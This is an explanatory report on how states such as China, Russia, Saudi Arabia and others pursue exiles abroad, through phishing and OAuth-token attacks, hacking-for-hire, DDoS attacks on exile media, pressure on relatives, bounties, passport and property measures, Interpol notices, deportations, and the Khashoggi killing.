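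Brown and colleagues uncovered more than a hundred web domains and, by their count, dozens of targets over nine months. ICIJ, which worked with them, gives a more cautious count of a dozen or more. The targets included three Uyghur organisations, Tibetan activists, a Taiwanese media outlet and an ICIJ reporter. Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong democracy activist in Britain with a police bounty on her head, received at least 13 different phishing emails in a month. A leader of the World Uyghur Congress received an invitation from someone claiming to be a member of a regional parliament in Europe who had supported the Uyghur cause.

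The group also posed as an ICIJ journalist in a Signal message to an employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, who asked for an email as verification. The attackers sent one, but it didn't prove their identity because they controlled both accounts. They then returned to Signal with a link to "interview questions" that led to a fake login page.

Kuochun Hung, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese outlet Watchout, was harder to fool. In May 2025 someone claiming to be Yi-Shan Chen, a respected financial editor, emailed him to request an interview for ICIJ. Hung thought the questions too basic for a journalist of her standing and played along to see what would happen. The impersonator wrote mostly during office hours and once sent a link whose ending showed that it came from ChatGPT. In December, after Hung complained about his phone, the impersonator offered him a new Samsung, which never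 arrived. The Taiwanese magazine that the real Chen edits reported that the impersonator had approached at least five people in Taiwan and made the same offer to two of them. Nobody knows whether the phones existed or, if they did, whether the attackers had tampered with them.

GLITTER CARP made mistakes that suggest haste. Sender names often didn't match the email addresses, and Tohti's alert was in the wrong language. One message to a Tibetan activist gave three different names for its author, though its malware probably came from a separate group with some of the same targets. Brown and colleagues think such errors come from automation with little human checking. The attackers may not have cared much, because someone who sends enough emails needs only a few to work.

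### SEQUIN CARP's borrowed whistleblower

SEQUIN CARP put much more work into each target. On 4 June 2025 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that Bai Bin, a judicial assistant in Beijing, had fled to Japan after allegedly stealing court funds. On 17 June an X account in his name claimed that he was innocent and had documents to prove it. Three days later "Bai" emailed the same story to Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated *China Targets*, ICIJ's investigation of Beijing's pursuit of critics abroad. He praised ICIJ's work and sent a link to what he described as an archive of evidence.

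Alecci didn't click but kept replying to find out who was writing. She repeatedly asked for another way to get the documents, and nearly a month after the first email "Bai" sent a new link that used the same trick. After more than a dozen emails, he complained that he was frustrated. In September another supposed whistleblower tried the trick on her. An American defence reporter received a similar email about protests planned around a military parade in June 2025, but the link no longer worked by the time Citizen Lab saw it.

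The trick exploits OAuth, a system that lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password. When someone lets a scheduling app read their Google calendar, Google gives the app a token, a string of characters that works as a separate key to the account. SEQUIN CARP's link led to Google's real login page and then to a real permission screen, where the attackers' app requested permission to read, send and delete all of Alecci's email. Two-factor authentication would not have stopped them, because Alecci would have entered the code on Google's page herself and then approved the app.

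A new password doesn't necessarily lock the app out, since the app never used the old one. Brown and colleagues write that the token would keep working after a password change, but they add in a footnote that, under Google's rules, tokens with access to Gmail might stop working. The attackers' app requested access to Gmail, so it is unclear whether a new password would have stopped it. The reliable remedy is to remove the app from the account's list of connected services.

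SEQUIN CARP was careless with its false identities. The first email was signed "Bin Bai" but came from an account displaying the name Hans Witting, and four days later the same address displayed the name of a real China researcher in the United States. An X account under Witting's name followed the Bai account, and its partly hidden email address was consistent with the one used to write to Alecci. Brown and colleagues think the attackers probably ran both accounts and stole a real man's story. Someone who said he had helped Bai in Japan told them the X account wasn't Bai's. ICIJ tried to find Bai but couldn't.

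### How strong is the case against China?

Brown and colleagues have high confidence that both groups are affiliated with the Chinese government. The targets are people of interest to Beijing, and the Alecci emails began soon after ICIJ published *China Targets*. Both groups left traces of simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and SEQUIN CARP used a Chinese notification service to learn when someone clicked. The security companies Proofpoint, Volexity and Trend Micro had separately linked related activity to China.

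Each technical clue is weak on its own, since people in Singapore also write simplified Chinese and anyone could plant a few characters to mislead investigators. The combination is persuasive because it is hard to think of another government that would want the passwords of Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kongers and the journalists who write about them. Nobody has identified the agency that gave the orders. The Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that China opposes all cyberattacks and called transnational repression "a completely fabricated narrative".

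Brown and colleagues have only medium confidence that private contractors carried out the attacks. GLITTER CARP's servers had also featured in attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which would fit a company with several clients. SEQUIN CARP kept using the same technique after it failed, which the researchers take as a sign of a small budget. This is the weakest evidence for a contractor, since a provincial police office might also have a small budget and know only one technique.

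### I-Soon and the price of an inbox

The contractor theory is plausible mainly because of I-Soon, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked in February 2024. The documents showed that private firms developed spyware, phishing kits and other tools and sold them to China's intelligence ministry, army and police. The leak also linked hired firms to infrastructure from earlier attacks on Tibetans and Uyghurs. I-Soon charged modest prices: about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website.

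The two Vietnamese prices suggest that a government office with an ordinary budget can afford hacking at this level, but they don't measure the cost of breaking into an exile group. They are what customers paid, so they include the company's profit but not whatever the state spent on choosing targets and reading the stolen material. A ministry presumably has more security staff than a group of activists, which would make it more expensive to hack, and it also has more to steal, which would make its data worth more.

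In March 2025 the US Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including I-Soon employees and two officers of China's police ministry. It alleges that I-Soon worked for at least 43 different police and state security bureaus and charged them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each inbox it hacked. I-Soon's victims included a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party. The indictment, which Courthouse News quotes, describes some victims as "prominent overseas critics" of the Chinese government. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a "smear", according to Fortune (2025).

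At those prices, access to every inbox in a 20-person organisation would cost between $200,000 and $1.5 million. A state would rarely need them all, since one well-connected person's mail reveals much of what the others are doing. But the price range covers all of I-Soon's victims, including American government agencies, so we can't say where a small exile group would fall within it.

The way I-Soon charged may matter as much as the amount. If a bureau paid only for the inboxes I-Soon got into, the company bore the cost of failures and had good reason to make many cheap attempts. Prosecutors also allege that some hackers broke into systems on their own initiative and then sold the data to the government. A company could therefore target an exile whom no official had chosen, because it guessed that someone would pay.

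TechRepublic's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* reports that I-Soon also trained police ministry employees in hacking and sold them phishing and password-cracking software. One product could take over Twitter accounts, which would let a customer read a dissident's messages and post as the dissident.

### Why phishing is more common than spyware

The main advantage of phishing is that attackers lose little when it fails. An activist who reports a fake login page may deprive them of a web address, whereas Apple, if it learns of a flaw that a spyware company depends on, can fix it on every iPhone, which affects all the company's customers. A stolen password can also expose years of old messages within minutes. Spyware is still worth the money to a state that wants an exile's encrypted chats, location or in-person conversations, because a stolen email password doesn't give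 direct access to these.

States can use both. In 2019 Citizen Lab and others discovered a Chinese campaign that used software flaws to hack the iPhones and Android phones of Uyghurs and Tibetans around the world.

Phishing attempts against exiles almost certainly outnumber spyware attacks, but nobody has a reliable count of either. ICIJ and its partners interviewed more than 100 targets of Beijing's repression and found that about half had experienced online smears, hacking attempts or phishing, but the figure doesn't separate phishing from the other two. Jiang Shengda, a Chinese artist and activist in Paris, told ICIJ that he gets two to four phishing emails a day. Many imitate supermarkets and postal services, as ordinary criminals' emails do, so some may have nothing to do with Beijing. However, he noticed an increase after ICIJ wrote about his family.

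Ordinary crime also makes larger datasets harder to interpret. Cloudflare (2026), an American company that protects websites and filters email, flagged nearly 10 percent of about 29 million emails to civil society groups as possible phishing. The most imitated brands included Apple, Docusign and American Express, which suggests that many senders wanted money. About 17 percent of the flagged emails impersonated someone the recipient knew and trusted, which is closer to what happened to Tohti and the World Uyghur Congress.

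Successful break-ins are even harder to count. The stories of Tohti, Hung and Alecci are public partly because all three became suspicious in time. Someone who typed a password into GLITTER CARP's page without suspecting anything would probably never have contacted Citizen Lab.

### Attacks that block instead of spy

Some attackers want to stop people from reading what an exile organisation publishes, rather than to read its messages themselves. The usual method is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it slows down or fails. These attacks matter especially to exile media, because readers in the home country often have no other way to reach them.

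In December 2025 elTOQUE, a Cuban news site run by exiles, received nearly 427 million malicious requests. The site believes the attackers were after its tracker of the peso's unofficial exchange rate, which the Cuban government has called "economic terrorism". Cuba blocked the site the same month. The Moscow Times, which moved to Amsterdam after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, received 123 million malicious requests in July 2025, peaking at 319,000 a second. Freedom House's *Cyberattacks as a Tactic of Digital Transnational Repression* (2026) notes that the attack came on the anniversary of Russia declaring the paper "undesirable", a designation that exposes its staff to prosecution.

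Attackers sometimes pause until a site's temporary defences expire, then start again. They can also use a flood of requests to hide their search for a way in. On one day in November 2025, China Digital Times, an American site that republishes material China has censored, received about 21,000 suspicious requests, almost all of which were stopped by a single security rule. The requests seem to have come from bots looking for a way into the site's systems. A break-in could expose the names of its editors, some of whom travel to China and could face arrest there.

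Both outlets and The Moscow Times use Project Galileo, Cloudflare's free protection programme. Exile news sites in the programme received 41 billion requests between February 2025 and January 2026. Cloudflare classed nearly 5 percent of them as malicious, almost four times the rate for all news organisations in the programme.

The comparison is less informative than it looks. Five percent of 41 billion is about two billion requests, and the attacks on elTOQUE and The Moscow Times alone account for more than a quarter of that, if Cloudflare counted them in the same way. Without a few large attacks, the average could be much lower. The rate also rises when a government blocks a site at home, because legitimate visits fall and an attack of the same size makes up a larger percentage of the traffic. Finally, Cloudflare sampled traffic from organisations in its programme, some of which may have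 joined because they had already been attacked.

Freedom House notes that Cloudflare did not attribute the attacks to governments. The timing of the two largest examples makes Cuba and Russia natural suspects, but anyone can rent a service that floods a website with traffic, and a government's supporters may do so without being asked. Cloudflare's figures are good evidence that some exile outlets face severe attacks, but we can't tell from them whether a typical exile outlet is four times as likely to suffer one, or how often a state is responsible.

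## How are exiles pressured through their relatives, documents and reputation?

A state can pressure exiles without breaking into their accounts. In May 2024 Jiang Shengda, the Chinese artist in Paris who gets several phishing emails a day, was about to speak at a protest against Xi Jinping's visit to France when his mother rang from Beijing. He assumed the police had made her call, and he didn't answer. He later learned that officers had phoned his parents' home and demanded that his father come out to meet them in the middle of the night. They warned that if Jiang embarrassed "the big leader" during the visit, it would be "difficult for us to handle". ICIJ reported the episode in *China Targets*.

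### How coercion by proxy works

The state first has to learn that someone abroad is worth pursuing. Jiang protested openly, building a symbolic wall in front of the Chinese embassy, but officials can also get names from social media, hacked accounts or photographs of crowds. At the World Uyghur Congress's assembly in Sarajevo in October 2024, an organiser confronted two Chinese men, still unidentified, who were filming participants with their phones. Nuria Zyden, a Uyghur who lives in Dublin, had noticed the same men earlier on an airport minibus in Frankfurt.

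Officials can then usually find the exile's relatives in family records the state already holds, and a stolen inbox can show them which relatives and friends the exile is closest to. Adrian Zenz, who studies Chinese policy in Xinjiang, concluded from government documents that security officers keep a database of people linked to the Congress and of their families.

Next, the authorities visit or detain the relatives. Plainclothes police met Jiang's parents for months, sometimes in teahouses or private restaurant rooms, before his parents told him. In February 2025, two days after Carmen Lau protested in London against a new Chinese embassy, Hong Kong police came to her aunt and uncle's home at 7 a.m. and kept them at a station for about five hours. They questioned another aunt nine days later. The Irish Times reported in *China Targets* (2025) that police or officials began intimidating several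 exiles' relatives within hours of a public act by the exile, which would be hard to do unless someone was watching the event or online coverage of it.

Finally, a relative passes on the demand. After the Sarajevo assembly, Zyden's mother rang her for the first time in ten years, using a WeChat number that Zyden said a local official had provided. Another relative asked why Zyden didn't think about their safety. In January an officer rang Zyden himself and told her to relax, as if he were protecting her family. A call from a parent after ten years of silence is much harder to ignore than an email from a stranger. The state can then keep watching the exile's posts and public appearances to see whether the call worked.

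States often pressure exiles to keep silent, but they may also want them to return or to spy. Safeguard Defenders ranks pressure on relatives first among the methods China uses to make fugitives return. Court records that ICIJ reviewed show that Chinese authorities have also forced or lured exiles into spying on one another. Spying is probably the greater danger for a laboratory, because a researcher with no interest in politics could be made to spy on her employer by threats to her parents.

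A leaked 2013 presentation by police in Tekes County, Xinjiang, lists 18 ways to control people they consider a threat. One is the "emotional influence of kinship". Others include reducing a target's income, forbidding them to return from abroad, making associates suspect one another and looking for "immoral behavior". The slides were for officers working inside China, but ICIJ found that the methods matched those in secretly recorded interrogations, and in calls and messages between 11 officers and nine people overseas. This is good evidence that officers use the same techniques on exiles, though nobody can show that they learned them from this county's slides.

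### Why the host state's police can do little

The officer who makes the threat and the relatives he threatens are both in the origin state, where the host state's police can't arrest him or protect them. The only event in the host state is a phone call from a worried parent, which is not a crime. Dutch prosecutors examined 24 reports of harassment and intimidation linked to China and concluded in 2020 that they couldn't bring charges, because the alleged offenders were in China. Krissy Barrett of the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary hearing that perpetrators know how to stay out of reach of a direct investigation.

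Most of the people ICIJ and its partners interviewed had not gone to the police. Police told several of those who had that there was no evidence of a crime. After Hong Kong put a bounty on Lau, a London counterterrorism officer advised her to stay away from protests and limit her online activity, which was roughly what the Hong Kong police wanted her to do. Officers in her town suggested a camera and a personal alarm. Irish police say they are investigating Zyden's complaint.

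### What three interview studies found

ICIJ and 42 media partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said that police or state security officials had intimidated or questioned their families. Sixty believed that they had been followed or spied on, 27 had faced an online smear campaign, 22 had received physical threats or been assaulted by Communist Party supporters, and 19 reported suspicious messages or hacking attempts. Reports of pressure on relatives were thus more than twice as common in this group as reports of hacking attempts, though the real gap may be smaller because some hacking goes unnoticed.

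ICIJ's *Inside China Targets* explains that reporters approached people who were already targets, listed the tactics each described on a spreadsheet, and checked their accounts against recordings, officers' messages and screenshots. Because the sample included only targets, the figure of one half can't be used to estimate how many Chinese emigrants face pressure through their families. It may also be wrong for targets as a whole. The exiles who are most afraid for their relatives have the most reason to refuse an interview, which would make the figure too low. But reporters find prominent activists most easily, and the police may visit their families more often, which would make it too high.

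The Citizen Lab study *No Escape* (Aljizawi, Anstis and colleagues, 2024) covered many more origin states. It drew on interviews, held between August 2022 and March 2024, with 85 women, a category that included non-binary and gender-diverse people. The participants came from 24 countries and lived in 23. Iran and China were the most common countries of origin, with 13 participants each, and ten of those from China were Uyghurs. Fifty-two participants were human rights defenders and 30 were journalists.

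The researchers found participants through Citizen Lab's contacts, referrals from earlier participants and publicly reported cases. Each woman had to believe that a state or its affiliates had targeted her digitally, but the researchers did not verify individual attacks or who was behind them. They warn that they may have missed women who had already given up activism, and that some participants may have played down the threats to seem strong while others may have stressed them to show that their work mattered. The study is good evidence of what sexualised threats are like and how women respond, but it included no men for comparison, so we can't use it to judge how much worse women fare than men in the same position.

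For *Digital Security Under Compound Threats*, the smallest of the three studies, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 North Korean defectors, not necessarily activists, who were living in north-eastern China without legal status. The Chinese government treats most such people as illegal migrants and may send them back, so they can't ask the local police for help. Nine participants mentioned North Korean monitoring of calls and messages. One said that an aunt phoned right after the escape and used words that "couldn't possibly have been her own". Some participants thought that relatives whom the authorities had not yet prosecuted might already be informants.

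Many of their precautions protected them less than they thought. Some borrowed phones for sensitive calls to keep them off their own records, without realising that the phone company still logs both numbers and the time. Eleven had switched to new accounts but re-added their old contacts on the same device, which makes the new accounts easy to link to the old ones. To hide a link to relatives, exiles have to hide whom they contact and when, as well as what they say.

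Meng and colleagues recruited participants through trusted intermediaries, and those participants could then refer others. They did not advertise because that could have led the Chinese or North Korean authorities to the defectors. The researchers acknowledge that this method tends to miss the most isolated people. They also did not examine phones to check whether the surveillance participants described was real. The study covered only 19 people from one region, so it can suggest how such pressure works but not how common it is.

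### Bounties, passports and frozen property

Hong Kong offers bounties for exiles. On Christmas Eve 2024 its police announced warrants for six activists, including Lau, and offered about $130,000 for her capture. By April 2025, before the warrants over the "Hong Kong Parliament", 19 people were on the bounty list. Hong Kong police can't arrest anyone in Britain, but a bounty gives strangers there a reason to help the police. In March 2025 five of Lau's neighbours received anonymous letters, posted from Hong Kong, with a recent photo of her. The letters encouraged them to take her to the Chinese embassy and collect the money. Hong Kong's Security Bureau told ICIJ that the government doesn't send anonymous letters.

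The authorities also froze Lau's bank account, along with those of 126,000 other people who had left, according to ICIJ. Most of them were presumably ordinary emigrants, since the number of wanted activists is far smaller. The bureau told ICIJ that it would take every measure against suspects who had fled, including "cutting off their funding sources".

Russia built a much broader system in 2026. Under a law that Vladimir Putin signed on 4 August, the justice ministry keeps a public register of people abroad whom it accuses of evading punishment. Meduza's *Russia passes ‘civil death’ legislation to freeze exiled critics’ money* reports that people on the register can't use their Russian bank accounts, sell a flat or a car, or log in to the state's online services. Nobody may act for them under a power of attorney, so a mother in Moscow can't sell her son's flat. Consulates won't issue them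 a passport, register their marriage or obtain their educational records. Consular staff won't visit them if another country jails them, but will still certify that they are alive.

The law covers people convicted of any crime and people fined for one of a short list of political offences, such as "discrediting" the army, calling for sanctions or breaking the rules for "foreign agents". Russian authorities say they want to stop people from evading punishment while still using Russian banks and government services, The Kyiv Independent reports. Pyotr Tolstoy, a deputy speaker of parliament, was more candid, saying that "the wallet is a liberal's most sensitive organ" and predicting that many exiles would change their stance, according to Corcoran's *Putin’s Long Arm Turns Exile Into 'Civic Death'*.

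The restrictions are officially temporary. Someone who owes only a fine, usually 30,000 to 50,000 rubles, could in theory pay it and leave the register. An exile sentenced to prison has to get the conviction overturned or go home and serve the sentence.

Some of these practices predate Russia's new law. Holod's *Госдума захотела ввести новые ограничения для уехавших россиян* (2025) reported that Russian consulates already refused passports to criminal suspects and people with an unserved sentence. They could also refuse people with debts of 30,000 rubles or more if a bailiff had barred them from leaving Russia. Belarus has long forbidden its consulates to issue passports to any of its citizens, as Human Rights Watch's *Russia plans civic death law for exiled critics* (2026) notes. The new Russian law adds the public register and much broader measures against exiles' property.

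A separate law, in force since 1 September, lets the authorities seize or freeze an exile's property, such as a flat, before a court has ruled. The Moscow Times' *Putin signs law to seize property of exiled dissidents before trial* (2026) describes confiscation as soon as officials file a charge. Meduza's *Putin signs law allowing seizure of property in Russia belonging to citizens* (2026) instead describes a precautionary freeze that lasts until the person pays the fine, though the property may be worth far more than the fine.

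The passport ban also makes it harder for exiles to stay in their host state. OSW's *Russia* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw think tank, points out that Russians in the European Union need valid passports to renew their right to stay, and predicts that the problem will affect several thousand people within a few years. RFE/RL reports that many countries are also making it harder for Russians to get documents. An engineer on a work visa may be more vulnerable than a recognised refugee, who doesn't usually depend on the origin state's consulate for papers.

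Russia has used the register sparingly so far. It opened at the end of October 2026 with 12 names, including the former oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and had 46 after the ministry added the politician Ilya Yashin on 27 November, according to UA.News' *Russia’s Justice Ministry registry grows to 46 names*. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the rights group First Department, expects hundreds within a year, while Corcoran writes that the law could affect tens of thousands. Smirnov's figure seems more realistic in the short term because the ministry decides each case individually, but exiles not on the list may keep quiet to stay off it.

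### Smears, exposure and sexualised threats

Exiles' relatives can be targeted both abroad and in their home country. Aljizawi and colleagues describe an Iranian journalist, whom they call Noushin, who works for a news site run by exiles. Anonymous accounts have threatened to rape her, put her in a bag and take her to Iran. Someone also found her son's social media profile, sent him explicit images and threatened to assault her in front of him. Her parents in Iran have received threats too.

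Noushin blames the Iranian government and its supporters. Participants in the study attributed attacks to officials, paid trolls, other members of the diaspora and volunteers who support the regime. Victims often can't tell who is writing to them. Lau has received rape and death threats from anonymous accounts on X. A threat that may come from a state is more frightening than the same words from an ordinary troll, because a state can arrest the victim's relatives or send someone to attack her. Sexual smears can turn a woman's own community against her if it holds strict ideas about family honour.

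Other smears distort an exile's political views, call her a foreign agent or exploit divisions in the diaspora. Exploiting divisions resembles the advice in the Tekes County slides to make associates distrust one another. It can work even if nobody believes a particular story, because exiles who suspect informers among them stop meeting.

Careful people can lose their privacy through less careful people they work with. A Russian feminist group kept personal details away from the accounts it used for activism. When it began to organise anti-war activities with other, less strict exile groups, one member's details leaked from a chat. She said Russian security agents then threatened her.

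Attackers can also reduce an exile's audience without frightening her. Many participants described coordinated false complaints to social media companies, which sometimes blocked the exiles' accounts. Two Iranian women suddenly gained tens of thousands of fake Instagram followers. Because the fake followers never responded to posts, Instagram's ranking system classed the pages as uninteresting and stopped showing them to real followers.

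### Does the pressure silence exiles or harden them?

Pressure drives some exiles out of activism, while others carry on. Some members of Jiang's activist group left after police also put pressure on their families. CIVICUS Lens' *Democratic states have been slow to recognise Chinese transnational repression*, an interview about the ICIJ investigation, concludes that many activists abroad have stopped their advocacy because they feared for relatives at home. Some of the women in *No Escape* withdrew for at least a time, and many doubted whether activism was worth it. Others continued because they took the attacks as a sign that their work was hurting the government.

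Many exiles became less visible without quitting. Some women avoided large gatherings of exiles because they feared spies, and others moved from public speaking to research, writing or organising in small groups. Lau wears a mask in public and sees fewer people. This may be enough for a government that mainly wants to keep exiles away from cameras and crowds.

Jiang gave his speech in Paris and told the crowd about the threats. The pressure on his family then stopped, but the officers had wanted quiet during Xi's visit, which was over, so this doesn't show that defiance works. In March 2025 they returned and told his father that Jiang should stop working with "Teacher Li", an activist in Italy with 1.9 million followers on X.

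Cutting off relatives doesn't reliably protect them either. Lau no longer has any contact with her family in Hong Kong, but the police still questioned her aunts and uncle. Zyden's family had asked her to cut ties years before officials put her mother back on the phone. The pressure probably weakens when relatives have emigrated or died, or when the state has already done its worst to them, because it then has little left to threaten.

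We can't tell from any of these studies which response is most common. ICIJ and Citizen Lab probably missed many exiles who had gone silent, so stories of persistence are almost certainly over-represented.

People can also get used to the danger. Of the nine North Korean defectors who had lived in China for three years or more, six had relaxed their precautions because nothing bad had happened, even though they understood the risks no better than before. Two had learned more about surveillance and replaced general fear with specific precautions. The ninth was still vigilant and was exhausted. Meng and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't observe these changes as they happened. Still, an organisation that protects exiles for years should expect some of them to become careless in the same way.

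Too much caution can also keep exiles from finding help. One participant used a phone that could only make calls, believing it would leave fewer traces. They learned only during the interview that a group in the same city had been helping defectors for years.

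## When does pursuit end in forced return or killing?

Physical transnational repression usually involves the host state's own police or immigration officers, and rarely an assassin. Of the 126 incidents that Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recorded in 2025, 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations. The other 29 were killings, attempted killings, assaults, renditions or unexplained disappearances.

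A single operation may account for much of this pattern. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China, and Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan write that this cemented China's status as the leading perpetrator. This suggests they counted each man as a separate incident. If so, one decision by the Thai government accounted for 40 of the year's 48 unlawful deportations, and a year without such a decision would look quite different.

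### Why nearby host states are the most dangerous

More than half of the 2025 incidents, 69, took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa. Another 21 were in the Middle East and North Africa, and eight were in Eurasia. More incidents have occurred in Thailand since 2014 than in any other country.

Gorokhovskaia told AFP that immigration restrictions keep most dissidents from getting far (The Straits Times, *‘Transnational repression’ worsened in 2025*). Cambodians, for instance, flee to Thailand, and Russians to Turkey. Exiles therefore collect in countries whose governments have little objection to the origin state's actions and may want something from it. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan find that in Asia, Beijing both applies pressure and provides money. In East Africa, governments help one another keep activists quiet around elections.

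An engineer whom foreign companies want to hire can probably get a visa for a distant democracy more easily than a village activist can. The engineer would then avoid the places close to home, where exiles are in the most danger.

### Return by friendly security services

The 40 Uyghurs had hoped to reach Turkey but spent more than ten years in Thai immigration detention, with little access to lawyers or doctors. Thailand deported them despite their hunger strike, other countries' offers to resettle them, and requests from UN refugee officials to visit them. Its deputy foreign minister said the deportations had avoided "retaliation from China". In the following months China promised to invest in Thai agriculture, car manufacturing and data industries, though nobody has shown that these promises were a reward for the deportations.

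Thailand has helped Vietnam too. Thai officials let Vietnamese police into immigration detention centres, where they pressed members of the Hmong and Montagnard minorities to go home. In November 2025 Thailand deported Y Quynh Bdap, co-founder of a Montagnard rights group, to face terrorism charges in Vietnam. CIVICUS Lens notes that the UN had recognised him as a refugee.

Kizza Besigye, a Ugandan opposition leader, disappeared in Nairobi in November 2024 after traveling there for a book launch. He is now on trial for treason in Uganda. Kenya at first denied involvement in his abduction, but six months later its foreign minister admitted that Kenyan officers had helped Ugandan agents. Officials defended the operation by citing the "national interest" and trade with Uganda. In January 2025, armed men in Nairobi seized Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president, assaulted her and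 tried to get into her phone. They released her after rights groups quickly raised the alarm. Her political movement blames Tanzanian agents.

A country can also hand someone over to a state they never belonged to. In December 2024 Lebanon arrested Abdulrahman Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian-Turkish poet, at Egypt's request. The United Arab Emirates then asked for him through a council of Arab interior ministers, because he had criticised its authorities in a social media post. Lebanon handed him over in January 2025 while his appeal was still pending, according to CIVICUS Lens. He isn't an Emirati citizen and was not in the Emirates at the time of the alleged offence. An exile who lives somewhere safe may face more danger on a short trip through a country like Lebanon than during the rest of the year.

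### Interpol notices

At least 11 of the detentions and deportations in 2025 involved Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 member countries but has no power to arrest anyone. A Red Notice is a request for those forces to find and provisionally arrest a person, and each country decides whether to act on it. Interpol's constitution forbids members to use the organization for political ends.

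Interpol's checks are limited. A task force of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, roughly one per person per working day, as well as less formal alerts known as diffusions. Under Interpol's rules, reviewers must presume that a member state's submission is reasonable, whatever that state's record. In January 2026 the BBC reported, based on leaked documents, that Interpol had approved about 90 percent of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks following the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. About half of the complaints against Russian notices succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so we can't conclude that half of all Russian notices are political, but the reviewers clearly missed many that were.

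Three cases from 2025 show how a bad Interpol notice can affect the people it names. Police at Nairobi airport detained Yassir Arman, a Sudanese opposition politician, and released him a day later when they realised that Sudan's request was political. Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, Salvadoran human rights lawyers living in Spain, had to fight extradition before Interpol withdrew the notices against them and Spain granted them asylum. Polish border guards detained Aysoltan Niyazova, a Turkmen activist, on the same notice that had led to her detention in Croatia three years earlier. Interpol cancelled it in February 2026, 24 years after issuing it.

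None of these four people went back to the state that wanted them. In countries with independent courts, an exile named in a Red Notice mostly loses time, money and the freedom to travel. A notice is more dangerous where the police would gladly hand the person over and need only an excuse.

Two barristers, Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, argue on their blog, Red Notice Monitor, that 11 is a serious understatement. Many people learn of a notice only when a border guard stops them, while others lose a visa or a bank account and never find out why. Keith and Davies make their living from such cases, but they are almost certainly right, since Freedom House counts only physical incidents and most notices are not public.

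### Deportation by democracies

Sometimes the origin state doesn't have to request an exile's return, because the host state deports them anyway. In June 2026 Germany deported Asadullo Boboev, a Tajik opposition activist, and his 19-year-old son, and Tajik authorities detained Boboev as soon as he landed. According to CIVICUS Lens, he was the fourth activist since 2023 to be detained immediately after Germany deported them to Tajikistan. In 2025 the United States deported Leonid Melekhin, a Russian opposition activist, and Artyom Vovchenko, a deserter from the Russian army. Russia arrested both when they arrived.

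US authorities also sent dozens of asylum seekers, including Christian converts and people who had joined the women's rights protests, back to Iran on chartered flights. The Iranian American Legal Defense Fund says that immigration officers first let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees to persuade them to return. Their fate is unknown. Freedom House doesn't count people deported from the United States if it can't establish what happened to them, so its total of 126 probably includes none of these Iranians.

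These cases qualify the finding that democracies almost never help foreign security services hunt exiles. An immigration official who is only enforcing the rules can produce the same result. Different parts of one government may also work against each other. In the same year as these deportations, the US government imposed visa bans on Thai officials for returning the Uyghurs. The risk is greatest for people without a secure right to stay.

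### The murder of Jamal Khashoggi

Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist, moved to the United States in September 2017 and wrote critical columns for the Washington Post. On 2 October 2018, a month after the assault on al-Masarir in London, he entered the Saudi consulate in Istanbul to collect a document he needed in order to marry. Saudi agents killed him there and dismembered his body, which has never been found.

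In 2019 Agnès Callamard, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, pieced together the preparations, partly from recordings held by Turkish intelligence. Khashoggi had first come to the consulate unannounced on 28 September with his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz. The staff treated him well and told him to return on 2 October. By 14:27 on 28 September, 13 minutes before his flight left Istanbul, a security attaché at the consulate had confirmed the return date by telephone to Maher Mutreb, a Saudi intelligence officer.

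Fifteen Saudi officials, including Mutreb and a forensic doctor, then flew to Istanbul, nine of them on a private jet with diplomatic clearance. On the day, the consul general told non-Saudi employees to stay away or leave by noon, according to witnesses Turkish prosecutors interviewed.

US intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman approved an operation to "capture or kill" Khashoggi. ODNI's *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021), the declassified summary, gives three main grounds: his absolute control of the security services, his support for violence against dissidents abroad, and the makeup of the team, which included seven men from a guard unit that answers only to him. The published text cites no recorded order, so the conclusion is an inference from how the Saudi state works, though a strong one. The agencies did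 not know how far in advance Saudi officials had decided to harm Khashoggi. The crown prince denies ordering the killing.

### What spyware contributed to it

The best evidence of surveillance before Khashoggi's murder concerns Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Quebec whose movements matched those of a device infected with Pegasus. He and Khashoggi often discussed projects to promote human rights in Saudi Arabia. In one message, Khashoggi compared the crown prince to Pac-Man, saying that the more victims he eats, the more he wants.

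One day in the summer of 2018, Abdulaziz bought something on Amazon and later received a text with a fake DHL delivery notice containing a Pegasus link. Citizen Lab's *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018), published the day before the murder, concluded with high confidence that KINGDOM, the operator that also targeted al-Masarir, had infected his iPhone. The researchers couldn't prove he had tapped the link and had no forensic data from the phone. But if the infected phone was someone else's, that person would have had to interest Saudi Arabia and also move between a home connection and the university network on the same two evenings as Abdulaziz.

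Abdulaziz said the text came to his personal phone and that he used a separate phone for activism. If his chats with Khashoggi were only on the activism phone, Pegasus could not have copied them, though it could still have picked up his half of a call through the personal phone's microphone.

The evidence about Khashoggi's wife, Hanan Elatr, points to a different government, the United Arab Emirates. A Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) found that someone had sent her Pegasus links in November 2017 and April 2018, twice posing as her sister. Amnesty International could not tell whether these attempts worked, because Android phones don't keep the necessary logs. In a December 2021 interview, the Post's Dana Priest described a further examination by Marczak (Bennett, 2021, *Pegasus Spyware Placed on Phone of Jamal Khashoggi’s Wife Before his Murder*). He found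 that while the UAE was detaining Elatr in April 2018, someone typed the address of a Pegasus site into one of her phones by hand, and the phone began to install the spyware. Marczak could not confirm that the installation finished but assumed it did, because nobody tried again.

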